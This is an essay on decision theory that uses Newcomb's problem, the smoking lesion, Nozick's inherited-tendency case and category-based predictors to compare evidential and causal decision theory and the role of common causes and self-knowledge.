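# Can a Fixed Category Cause a Choice? Agent Types, Lineages and Predictors in Decision Theory

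## The question and the two theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose when the results of the options are uncertain. In most of its problems, the chooser can ignore where her choice comes from and weigh only what each option would bring. She cannot do this in a small family of problems, where something already true of her before she chooses (her parentage, her nationality, her character, the program she runs, even the whole past state of the world) is correlated with both her choice and what she stands to gain. A category is any such feature, by which one could sort deciders in advance. An agent type is a category defined by how its members reason or choose, and a lineage is a category defined by where they come from, such as who their parents were or how somebody made them. When a category is correlated with a choice, it may cause the choice or may only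 be correlated with it. Philosophers have disagreed for more than half a century about how much this difference should matter to the person choosing.

The disagreement grew out of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick put into print in 1969. You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before you came in, a predictor examined you and guessed which you would do, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. You know all this, and you know that the predictor is usually right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs like this:

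| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, adds conditions that most writers leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Once it has filled the boxes, nobody can change their contents, and you have ample time to think. You are free to reconsider in the ordinary sense, which does not require that the laws of nature leave your choice undetermined. The predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that it is right, and it is the same whichever choice you make.

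### Two ways to value a choice

One argument is that people who take one box nearly always find $1,000,000 in it, and people who take both nearly always find that box empty, so you should take one. The other is that the million is already either there or not, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way, so you should take both. Each argument rests on a general theory of choice.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act on which, given that you do it, you expect the best outcome. Write S₁ for "the predictor expected one box", S₂ for "the predictor expected both", and u for the money you get. The evidential value of an act A is then

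V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂)

where P(S | A), the probability of S given A, is P(S and A) divided by P(A). With R = 0.9, the sums come out as Neal gives them:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

On EDT, then, one-boxing is better by a wide margin. It has the higher evidential value whenever R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. If the opaque box could hold only ten times what the transparent one holds, the threshold would still be just 0.55. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and anyone who accepts the formula has to take one box at that accuracy.

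Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose effects you expect to be best, holding fixed whatever the act does not affect. Your act does not affect the prediction, so its probability enters without the "given A":

U(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂)

Let p be your probability that the predictor expected one box. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, and R does not appear in either expression, so on CDT you take both boxes however good the predictor is.

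This simple formula works because you can't influence the states in it at all. For the general case, David Lewis replaced S₁ and S₂ with a set of complete hypotheses about whether and how the things you care about depend on what you do, and averaged over those. Robert Stalnaker had earlier proposed using the probability that S would hold if you were to do A, an idea that Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed. These versions agree in Newcomb's problem.

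The restriction to states outside your influence is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His argument has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes, but it fails because studying changes his chance of passing. The case for two-boxing therefore depends on a claim about what influences what, which is why categories matter here.

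Neither side has persuaded the other. One-boxers point out that they end up richer than two-boxers. Causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer would have been richer still if she had taken both boxes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT but some other examples support EDT, and that a new theory is therefore needed to get them all right. According to functional decision theory, another rival, you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs.

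### Causes, common causes and interventions

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. An arrow from X to Y has a fairly definite meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains by way of interference from outside: for at least some setting of all the other variables, changing X makes a difference to Y. The simplest picture of Newcomb's problem with a category in it is this:

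```
Choice  <---  Category  --->  Prediction  --->  Opaque box
```

The choice and the contents of the box together determine what you get. Neither causes the other, but they are correlated because the category is a common cause of both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses the familiar example of a barometer. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury and also brings a storm. The falling mercury is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing it back up wouldn't prevent the storm. Probabilities alone don't show this. If C makes E more likely, then E also makes C more likely, so the correlation is the same whether C causes E, E causes C, or something else causes both.

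Once you know that the pressure has dropped, however, reading the barometer gives you no more information about the storm. Hans Reichenbach called this screening off. A fact C screens off A from B when P(B | C and A) = P(B | C), that is, when learning A doesn't change the probability of B once you know C. A common cause typically screens off its effects from one another.

An intervention, written do(X), sets the variable X from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. For example, pouring kerosene into a gas grill and lighting it with a match is an intervention on the flame. The gas knob no longer affects the flame, but the flame still cooks the meat. In a causal diagram, you represent an intervention by deleting the arrows into the variable and keeping the arrows out of it.

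*Causal Models* has a worked example with the same structure as the diagram above. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days but can't notice it. The deficiency raises both her chance of eating a banana and her chance of a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. Bananas don't cause migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she doesn't. Her evidential values are therefore about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so EDT, at least in its simplest form, recommends abstaining. If her act is instead treated as an intervention, it is no longer evidence about the deficiency. The probability of a migraine is then 0.26 either way, and the values are −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so she should eat the banana.

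If a blood test instead tells Cheryl she has the deficiency, her chance of a migraine is 0.9 whether or not she eats the banana, so she should eat it according to EDT as well. Knowing her category screens off her choice from the migraine. The two theories therefore disagree only while she doesn't know whether she has the deficiency.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. This diagnosis relies on the substantial assumption that a chooser can always intervene. The essay *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* takes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the common cause fully determines the choice. Nothing can then override the usual causes, so there is no intervention in the technical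 sense, but the chooser still has a decision to make, as a robot running a fixed program does. Even when something does override the common cause, the chooser may have no control over it. Random electrical fluctuations in her arm muscles, for example, would count as an intervention on which box she takes. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, similarly argues that one can fill in the details of Newcomb's problem so that the chooser should regard intervening as impossible for her.

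CDT can accommodate this, because the formula with P(S₁) requires only that you can't influence the prediction, whatever causes your choice. So it seems best to treat do(X) as a tool for working out what influences what, and to leave open whether real deciders ever act independently of prior causes.

### What a category can do

With these tools one can separate three questions that are easy to run together.

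- **Does the category influence the choice?** This is the arrow from category to choice. To test it, imagine changing the category by intervention and ask whether the choice would change.
- **Does the choice influence the category?** For a feature already in place before the choice, the answer is no, unless causes can run backwards in time, a possibility that Nozick set aside. Earlier acts are another matter. Someone who spends the year before the examination training herself into a habit of one-boxing does influence what the predictor finds.
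- **Is the choice evidence about the category?** This concerns probabilities, and the probabilities belong to a particular person with particular information. Cheryl's banana is evidence of her deficiency before the blood test and not after it.

EDT's recommendation depends on whether the choice is evidence about the category, and therefore about the box. CDT's depends on whether the choice influences anything that affects the payoff. Neither formula has a term for the category's influence on the choice, which is rather surprising because much of the argument about these cases concerns genes, upbringing and programs that supposedly make people choose as they do. If that influence matters, it does so indirectly, by explaining why the choice is evidence about the category, by affecting what a decider can find out about herself, or by leaving her with less to decide.

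A category is deterministic in the strict sense if all its members make the same choice in the problem at hand, so that membership settles the choice. The word can be confusing because people sometimes also use it for any category that is settled beforehand and that the decider can't change, such as place of birth, even though people born in the same town often choose differently. The strict sense is more useful here because every category in these problems is fixed beforehand, so the looser sense would cover them all.

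The predictor also complicates the question. Suppose it measures people's height and fills the box accordingly. Neal guesses that height does little to cause anyone's choice but might still help to predict it, because shorter people are more often women and sex could plausibly make a difference. By measuring height, the predictor makes it a cause of the prediction and therefore of what goes into the box, but adds no influence of height on the choice. A participant who wore thick soles to the examination might change what went into the box, but she would think about the problem exactly as she would have in flat shoes. If she learned that the predictor used height and reasoned from that, her height could begin to affect her choice, but only through what she knew.

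Height must still be connected with the choice, or the predictor could not use it. Reichenbach's principle is that when two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. In Neal's example that would be sex, which influences both height and the choice. So a predictor's success is a reason to think that *some* path connects the category with the choice, but not that the path starts at the feature the predictor reads.

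Any particular case therefore raises three questions. One is whether and how the category affects the choice. It may work through the decider's reasoning, by giving her the beliefs and desires she reasons from. It may instead bypass her reasoning, or, like height, have no effect on the choice at all.

The predictor's accuracy doesn't show whether a person's category settles their choice or only makes one choice likely. Imagine two equally large groups. In one version of the story, everyone in the first group takes one box, everyone in the second takes both, and the predictor mistakes a person's group one time in ten. In another version, the predictor always identifies the group correctly, but one member in ten of each group chooses differently from the rest. R is 0.9 in both versions, so EDT assigns the same expected payoffs, $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

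The last is what the decider knows. In the version where the predictor never mistakes the group, a decider who learns her group, and knows how the predictor treats it, knows what is in the opaque box before she chooses. Her choice is no longer evidence about anything that matters, and she takes both boxes under both theories. Neal does not count this as a Newcomb problem. In the version where the group settles the choice, a decider who learns her group learns what she is going to do. She then assigns probability zero to doing otherwise. EDT gives that act no value, because calculating P(S | A) would mean dividing by zero, but the CDT formula still gives it one.

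## An inherited tendency: Nozick's two fathers and the smoking lesion

The 1969 paper in which Nozick published Newcomb's problem also contains a story with no predictor. A man knows that either S or T is his father, but he doesn't know which. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties. The gene for it is dominant and S had two copies, so the man will die of it if S is his father but not if T is. According to a well-confirmed theory, anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency to behave as intellectuals and scholars do. S had this tendency, but T and the man's mother did not. The man must choose between going to graduate school and playing professional baseball. He would be somewhat happier as an academic, whether or not he will die young.

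Suppose he reasons that choosing graduate school would show that he has the tendency, so he would probably have the gene too and die by forty, while choosing baseball would make it likely that T is his father. He would much rather live as a ballplayer than die young as a scholar, so he chooses baseball.

Nozick thought this reasoning was wild. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, retell the story as "Academic Disease" and object that the man can't make it less likely that S is his father, so he can't make himself less likely to get the disease. His choice does change a probability in one sense, since someone who learned that he had chosen baseball might reasonably become more confident that T was the father. But this only changes what people have reason to believe about an event that took place before he was born, and he gives up a career he would have liked better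 to change it.

An argument from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the absurdity plainer. In Newcomb's problem, imagine a friend who has seen what is in the opaque box and wants you to do well. She would advise you to take both boxes whether or not the million was there, and you know this without asking her. Similarly, a geneticist who knew which man was the father would recommend graduate school in either case. It is hard to see why the son should do anything else just because he lacks information that wouldn't change the advice.

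The two stories have the same causal structure, so one-boxers who find the ballplayer's reasoning absurd need to explain why they accept similar reasoning in Newcomb's problem. Nozick noticed one difference that may matter. You can't explain why the opaque box is empty without mentioning the act of taking both boxes, because the predictor expected that act, but you can explain why the man has the gene without mentioning graduate school.

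In a note, Nozick also raised a doubt about his own example. The man already prefers the academic life, and this preference should be as good evidence of the tendency as choosing that life would be. If he prefers scholarship but picks baseball because of a calculation about genes, his choice doesn't make it likely that he lacks the tendency. For the example to work, the tendency would have to be detectable only from his parents' genes or his actual decisions, not from his preferences. It would also have to be probably absent in someone who decided against graduate school because of just such a calculation. Nozick said it wasn't clear how to work out these details coherently. Much of the later argument about inherited tendencies is an attempt to work them out or to show that it can't be done.

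### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is a simpler case with the same structure. It goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that a genetic defect both inclines people to smoke and gives them lung cancer. Tobacco companies promoted this sort of explanation because they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. In the thought experiment, a lesion does cause both the smoking and the cancer, smoking itself is harmless, and the person choosing enjoys smoking and knows all of this.

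Suppose that 20% of people carry the lesion, that 90% of carriers and 10% of everyone else smoke, and that cancer strikes 80% of carriers and 5% of the others. Among 1,000 people the numbers are:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 180, with 144 cases of cancer | 20, with 16 cases |
| Others | 80, with 4 cases | 720, with 36 cases |
| All | 260, with 148 cases (57%) | 740, with 52 cases (7%) |

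Cancer is about eight times as common among smokers. If a government forced all 1,000 people to smoke, 160 of the 200 carriers and 40 of the other 800 people would get cancer, a total of 200 cases, or 20%. If it instead stopped everyone from smoking, there would still be 200 cases.

Give the pleasure of smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, as the textbook does. Then, with V for evidential value and U for causal value:

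V(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 0.57 = −4.7

V(abstain) = −10 × 0.07 = −0.7

U(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 0.20 = −1

U(abstain) = −10 × 0.20 = −2

So on the simplest form of EDT she should quit smoking, while on CDT she should continue. Someone who follows EDT has the same reason to quit whether smoking causes cancer or only indicates the lesion, so the tobacco companies' story would not have persuaded her to keep smoking.

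Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, said that only an ostrich would count such a correlation as a reason to act. But he also considered a man who is unsure where the correlation comes from and thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both. Using the numbers above, let q be the probability that smoking produces the whole difference between 7% and 57%. Smoking then raises the expected risk of cancer by q × 50 percentage points, which lowers expected value by 5q, while the pleasure of smoking adds 1. So on CDT too, a smoker should quit if q is above about 0.2, and Stalnaker's man, with q at 0.5, clearly should. Anyone who feels that the person in the story should stop smoking may not have taken seriously the stipulation that smoking doesn't cause cancer, which is hard to believe of cigarettes.

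### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists accept that she should smoke and deny that EDT implies otherwise. Ellery Eells developed their best-known argument in 1981 and 1982. It is called the tickle defence, after a variant of Newcomb's problem in which you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. The tickle, or its absence, screens off your choice from the money.

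Real choosers seldom get such a signal, but Eells thought that a reflective person always has a substitute in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a metatickle. T stands for a full and true description of her beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in probabilities, and for the smoking lesion it goes as follows.

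1. The lesion leads a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which smoking is the best option.
2. So among people with the same beliefs and desires, carriers are no more likely to smoke than anyone else: P(smoke | T and lesion) = P(smoke | T and no lesion).
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so among these people smoking is no evidence of the lesion: P(lesion | T and smoke) = P(lesion | T and abstain).
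4. Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the lesion. Hence P(cancer | T and smoke) = P(cancer | T and abstain).
5. She knows T, so these are the probabilities she should use. Cancer is equally likely either way, smoking is pleasant, and on EDT she should smoke.

Suppose we add a craving to the example, which 11 out of 12 carriers have and 1 out of 12 other people have. Of those with the craving, 98% smoke, compared with 2% of those without it. These figures still give the earlier smoking rates of 90% for carriers and 10% for other people. Cancer affects 60% of people with the craving and about 7% of those without it, and in both groups the rate is the same for smokers and abstainers. Once a woman notices that she has the craving, her choice therefore gives her no further evidence about whether she will get cancer. Smoking is worth 1 − 6 = −5 to her and abstaining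 is worth −6, so EDT now favours smoking by the same margin as CDT.

Nozick's note contains an early form of this argument, since the ballplayer's preference for scholarship already provides any evidence that his choice of career would provide. Nozick treated this as a defect in the example. Eells thinks such cases generally work this way, at least for rational people, and so are no objection to EDT.

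Step 4 assumes, as Eells originally did, that the common cause screens off its effects from one another, which philosophers call a conjunctive fork. Some common causes may not behave like this. If the lesion were active in some carriers and dormant in others, and produced both the craving and the cancer only when active, then among carriers the craving would still be evidence of cancer. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defended EDT without the fork assumption and argued that the defence really presupposes something about the nature of rational deliberation. They seem right about where the difficulty lies. Whether the argument works depends mostly on steps 1 and 5, which concern how the lesion influences a person and what she can find out about herself.

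### Desires she doesn't notice

Step 5 requires her to know her own desires, and people often don't. Stalnaker stipulated that, if the genetic hypothesis is true, his man has no independent way to find out whether he has the nervous disposition that inclines people to smoke. Such a person's first sign of the disposition may be lighting a cigarette.

In the example, even fairly good self-knowledge isn't enough to make smoking the better choice on EDT. Suppose a woman's impression of whether she has the craving is right 99 times in 100, while what she does still depends on the craving itself. Nearly everyone who thinks she has the craving does have it, and nearly all of these people smoke. Hardly any abstain, and about 60% of those who do were mistaken about having the craving. So among people who think they have it, 60% of the smokers get cancer and only 28% of the abstainers do. Her choice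 is again strong evidence of whether she will get cancer. Abstaining is worth −2.8 and smoking −5, so on EDT she should quit. For smoking to be better, her impression would have to be right more than 998 times in 1,000. It would need to be that accurate because behaviour follows the craving so closely here that an act contradicting her impression is a good reason to doubt the impression.

An evidentialist can reply that this calculation wrongly assumes that a craving the agent hasn't noticed controls what she does. Someone who follows EDT decides by working out values from the probabilities and desires she is aware of, so an unnoticed craving isn't one of the inputs. If it makes her smoke anyway, it has bypassed her deliberation, and her smoking isn't a choice made according to EDT or any other theory. On this view, the 98% describes people who smoke on impulse, and she has no reason to apply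 it to herself while deliberating carefully.

The reply works for an ideal deliberator, but it leaves open what someone should do if she suspects she isn't one. Huttegger (2023) writes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells saw this problem and tried to deal with it by distinguishing conscious from unconscious beliefs.

Huttegger thinks the larger gap is that Eells never made clear where the beliefs and desires in T come from. She might have them at the start, or acquire them while she thinks. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, said that the ones that count are those she has at the end of deliberation, because she acts on those. This version needs no story about common causes, but deliberation has to end with the right beliefs and desires, and feedback could prevent that. Her leaning towards smoking is evidence about the lesion, which changes the values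 of the options and may in turn change how she leans. Brian Skyrms showed that such a process doesn't reliably bring EDT into line with CDT, even on Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions. Huttegger drops one assumption that all three shared and finds plausible models in which the theories agree much more often. They still conflict when a decider expects not to be fully effective as an agent. A woman who has resolved to abstain, but suspects that she will give in to the craving, seems to be in that position.

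### Causes that act on reasoning itself

Step 1 is open to a different objection. A lesion might change how a woman gets from her desires to a choice without changing the desires themselves. Suppose everyone enjoys smoking equally and knows it, but most carriers reason causally and smoke, while most other people reason evidentially and abstain. She could then learn nothing from her desires about whether she has the lesion, but she could learn a good deal from finding herself about to smoke.

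In Eells's answer, which Khan quotes, the decider believes that whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, overwhelmingly influences how she reasons, and that the common cause adds too little to matter. This belief is sensible for a lesion that causes cravings and tumours, but a philosopher can always describe a cause for which it would be false. Neal discusses lesions that alter the decision rule, and the forum post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a gene that most two-boxers have and one-boxers lack.

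The objection has more force in Newcomb's problem than in the smoking case. Smokers and non-smokers plausibly differ in what they want, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers all want more money. If they also agree about how the predictor works, they must differ mainly in how they reason, and a good predictor has probably detected that difference. Eells held that EDT, with the metatickle taken into account, recommends taking both boxes, but for this result the decider may have to know her decision rule as well as her beliefs and desires.

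Adding the rule to T creates another problem. If she knows her beliefs, her desires and her rule, and is sure she will follow the rule correctly, she can work out what she will do. The other act then has probability zero, so EDT assigns it no value. The craving example avoided this only because 2% of people acted against their craving. The defence therefore works only if she knows enough about herself for her act to stop being evidence, but not so much that she can rule out one of the acts.

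### A model with the decision theory inside it

Most versions of the smoking lesion don't say how the people in the population decide whether to smoke. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, fills this in with structural equations, a standard tool in the statistics of cause and effect. Each equation gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it. With G for the lesion, A for smoking, Y for cancer and U for utility, the ordinary version of the case is:

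```
G := f_G(ε_G)
A := f_A(G, ε_A)
Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)
U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U)
```

The sign := shows that causation runs from right to left. The functions can take any form, and Sjölander allows smoking to cause cancer in some people. In the usual story smoking never causes cancer, so changing A makes no difference to Y. An agent is a particular set of values for the error terms, which determine everything else about that person. An intervention on smoking replaces the second equation with a chosen value of A.

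Sjölander then adds two variables. D is the decision theory a person follows, and M is that person's subjective model of the world. The equation for smoking becomes

```
A := f_A(D, M, G, ε_A)
```

A person whose D is EDT or CDT picks the act that the theory ranks highest when she works out the values from M.

D and M together determine the act of anyone who follows EDT or CDT. The lesion still appears in the equation, but changing it while holding D and M fixed does not change that person's act. As Sjölander points out, if everybody followed one of these theories and the lesion influenced neither D nor M, it would have no effect on smoking. The lesion can make people smoke in this model only because some of them follow neither theory.

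This makes the evidentialist's reply about impulsive smokers more exact. The figures of 57% and 7% come from a mixed population. Suppose everyone in it used those figures to follow EDT. They would all abstain, 20% would get cancer, and abstaining would no longer be evidence about who is a carrier, since carriers would abstain as often as everyone else. With the values used earlier, the average outcome would be −2. If everyone followed CDT instead, they would all smoke, 20% would get cancer, and the average would be −1.

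Sjölander proposes this kind of comparison as a general measure of a theory's performance. The measure is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could get the whole population to follow the theory. CDT never does worse than EDT by this measure, provided that people's models are correct in the respects their theory uses and that the theory a person follows affects her utility only through what she does.

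The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor might detect which theory someone follows, or signs of it such as eye movements, and fill the box accordingly. Let Δ be the amount by which switching the population from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT then does better on average only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is 0.001, so EDT does better even if the predictor is only slightly sensitive to people's decision theories. A causal theorist can accept this result and still take both boxes, because the comparison concerns which theory a policy-maker should promote before the predictor looks, not what someone already facing the boxes should choose.

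### Whether the lesion can influence someone who reasons well

As Sjölander defines them, EDT and CDT both use averages over the population, so everyone who follows the same theory with correct models does the same thing, including people who can't stand cigarettes. Sjölander proposes an alternative, personal decision theory, on which each person chooses the act that she expects to be best for herself. Suppose that 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% better off abstaining. On CDT so defined, everyone smokes and 70% get the better result, whereas on personal decision theory everyone gets it.

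Sjölander proves that personal decision theory is the best of all theories by the policy-maker's measure, on the same two assumptions. This is hardly surprising, because the theory counts a model as correct only if a person knows from it exactly what each act would bring her, including whether she would get cancer, and people who know this choose well. The contrast with CDT is smaller than the definitions suggest. Sjölander suspects that some authors already had the individual's own utility in mind, and the probabilities in the usual formulas are the chooser's own, based on whatever she knows. A woman who knows she has a craving shouldn't use the 57% that holds for smokers in general, because that average leaves out the information on which the tickle defence relies.

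Personal decision theory still helps explain how a lesion could affect a good reasoner. Suppose, contrary to the usual story, that smoking caused cancer in carriers and was harmless to everyone else. A woman who knew how smoking would affect her would abstain if she had the lesion and smoke if she didn't. The lesion would make her less likely to smoke by giving her a reason to abstain. In the usual story it gives her no such reason, because a carrier's risk of cancer is high whether or not she smokes. It can still affect her choice by making cigarettes more enjoyable, as Eells described, and it isn't irrational to be influenced by that. She smokes because she likes it, and if she already knows how much she likes it, smoking gives her no new information about her health.

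The lesion could also act on M or D. If it gave her false beliefs about cigarettes, it would influence what she did even if she reasoned faultlessly from them. If it determined which decision theory she followed, then whether it had impaired her reasoning would depend on which theory is correct. If it turned people into causal reasoners, for example, a causal theorist would have to say that it had improved their judgement about smoking.

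## A predictor who sorts people into groups

A predictor doesn't have to rely on a lesion or a gene. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a game show in which an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants backstage and predicts their choices with 99% accuracy. The first contestant, a single working parent of three, says that most people who take one box win the million, takes one box, and wins it. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant's choice. Cassandra asked her only whether she studied philosophy. The student reasons that the million is already in the box or not, takes both boxes, and finds the opaque one empty. She leaves with $1,000, glad that she didn't take only one box and get nothing.

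Viger and colleagues side with the first contestant, for reasons about the coherence of a person's character that don't depend on this story. Neal objects that the student does the right thing even by the standards of most one-boxers. She knows that the only thing Cassandra learned about her is that she studies philosophy, and she has just heard what philosophy students think, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. The box might as well be transparent, and most defenders of EDT agree with causal theorists that you should take both boxes when you can see inside them.

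Suppose instead that the student has only just started philosophy, after a career in military intelligence, and has no idea what the other students think. Her own choice could then be evidence of what Cassandra predicted. If she takes both boxes and is a typical philosophy student, then most philosophy students probably do the same, and Cassandra probably expected it. But she may not think she is typical. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without knowing how former intelligence officers choose. Whether the student faces Newcomb's problem therefore depends on what she knows about her group and how typical of it she thinks she is.

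### How well groups can predict

Groups of people differ, on average, in almost everything. As Neal says, philosophy students probably differ from other people in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, and it would be a coincidence if they took one box exactly as often. The forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that, in surveys, philosophers and atheists lean towards two boxes, while theists and readers of Less Wrong, a forum about rationality, lean towards one. These people were answering a hypothetical question, though, and might choose differently with real money.

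Broad groups like these contain many people of both kinds, so a predictor would do better with narrower ones. One of Neal's examples is people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four yes-or-no attributes make 16 groups, but twenty make more than a million, which is too many to study one by one. The predictor would need a statistical model to estimate how people with each combination choose, though the attributes need not cause anyone's choice.

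Suppose the predictor uses groups that don't overlap and that together include everybody. Three numbers describe each group i:

- wᵢ is the group's share of the population.
- qᵢ is the proportion of its members who take one box.
- pᵢ is the probability with which the predictor predicts one-boxing for a member.

The shares and the one-boxing rates are facts about people, but the predictor can choose the p's. In Neal's worked example there are two groups, with w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 0.2, q₁ = 0.05 and q₂ = 0.55. Out of 1,000 people, that makes:

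| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| First group (800) | 40 | 760 |
| Second group (200) | 110 | 90 |
| Everyone | 150 | 850 |

The obvious method is to predict the more common choice in each person's group, which is two boxes for the first group and one box for the second. This correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). But R has to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers.

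The two rates are worth looking at separately because a predictor who expected everyone to take both boxes would predict 85% of these people correctly without any skill, and no one-boxer would ever find the million. In a passage that Neal quotes, Stalnaker recalls that he first imagined a predictor could be right 90% of the time in this way, since he thought that surely almost everybody would take both.

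To make the rates equal, the predictor has to randomise. One-boxers in group i make up a fraction qᵢwᵢ of the population, and the predictor is right about a fraction pᵢ of them. Two-boxers in the group make up (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ, and the predictor is right about 1 − pᵢ of those. Adding up the groups and dividing by the total number of one-boxers or two-boxers gives the two accuracies:

R₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

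R₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

The equal-accuracy condition is R₁ = R₂ = R. With the numbers from the example it becomes

(0.04p₁ + 0.11p₂) / 0.15 = (0.76(1 − p₁) + 0.09(1 − p₂)) / 0.85

Many pairs of p₁ and p₂ satisfy this equation. R is highest when p₂ = 1, and the equation then reduces to 0.733 + 0.267p₁ = 0.894 − 0.894p₁, so p₁ = 0.139 and R = 0.770. The predictor therefore expects one-boxing from everyone in the second group and from a random 14% of the first. It correctly predicts the choices of 77% of the people who take one box and 77% of those who take both, far above the 50.05% threshold above which EDT recommends taking one box.

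Accuracy can be much higher than this even when a group is badly divided. Suppose the first group contains a tenth of the population, 40% of its members take one box, and everyone else takes both. If the predictor expects one-boxing from 94% of this group and from no one else, R is 0.94.

The predictor still has to find out the q's, and asking people what they would do isn't reliable. Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor who tells a sample of people that its accuracy is R, bribes others to vouch for this, and watches what the sample does. If their choices don't allow an accuracy of R, the predictor announces a lower figure to a new sample, who may choose differently because of it. Once the announced figure matches what the predictor can achieve, the deception can stop, and later participants can have honest evidence of its accuracy. This process isn't guaranteed to end with an R above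 0.5005, but Neal thinks it quite likely will.

Such a scheme would be expensive and unethical, but it needs no new technology. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, wrote in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that no real person ever has faced or will face Newcomb's problem. Perhaps nobody ever will, but the category predictor shows that the problem requires nothing fantastical.

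### What the chooser knows about her group

Suppose you know all the w's, q's and p's in the example with two groups, but not which group you are in. This would be odd if the groups were defined by age or birthplace, but not if they were defined by brain volume or a gene variant. Before you choose, the probability that you are in the second group is 20%. Given that you take one box it is 73%, because 110 of the 150 one-boxers are in that group, and given that you take both it is only 11%. Everyone in the second group gets the million, as do 13.9% of people in the first, so

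P(million | one box) = 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.139 = 0.77

P(million | both) = 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.139 = 0.23

Now suppose that you learn your group. The prediction depended only on that group and a random draw, so your choice gives you no further evidence about it. The EDT values change as follows:

| What you know | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Not your group | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| That you are in the first group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
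| That you are in the second group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Your group screens off your choice from the prediction, as the blood test screened off Cheryl's banana from her migraine. So on EDT you should take one box if you don't know your group and both boxes if you do, whichever group it is. A causal theorist takes both boxes in all three rows. Much of the argument about category predictors is over whether the evidentialist's change of mind is reasonable.

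Neal makes the right sort of ignorance part of the definition of the problem. Let C stand for "the prediction is correct" and B for everything you know about yourself and the set-up. He requires that

P(C | one box and B) = P(C | both boxes and B) = R

The condition is that nothing a person knows privately, including how her deliberation is going, changes how much she trusts the prediction. Someone who knows p₁ and knows that she is in the first group doesn't meet it, because for her the prediction has a 13.9% chance of being right if she takes one box and an 86.1% chance if she takes both.

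If you have no evidence about which group you are in, the condition holds exactly. It can also hold when you know your group, as long as you don't know how its members tend to choose. Say you are from Paris and the predictor sorts people by city. If you take one box, you have observed one Parisian taking one box. This makes it more likely that Parisians generally do, and therefore that the predictor expects them to. You would normally learn very little from a single observation, but here you also know that the predictor achieves accuracy R by using cities, so people in different cities must choose quite differently.

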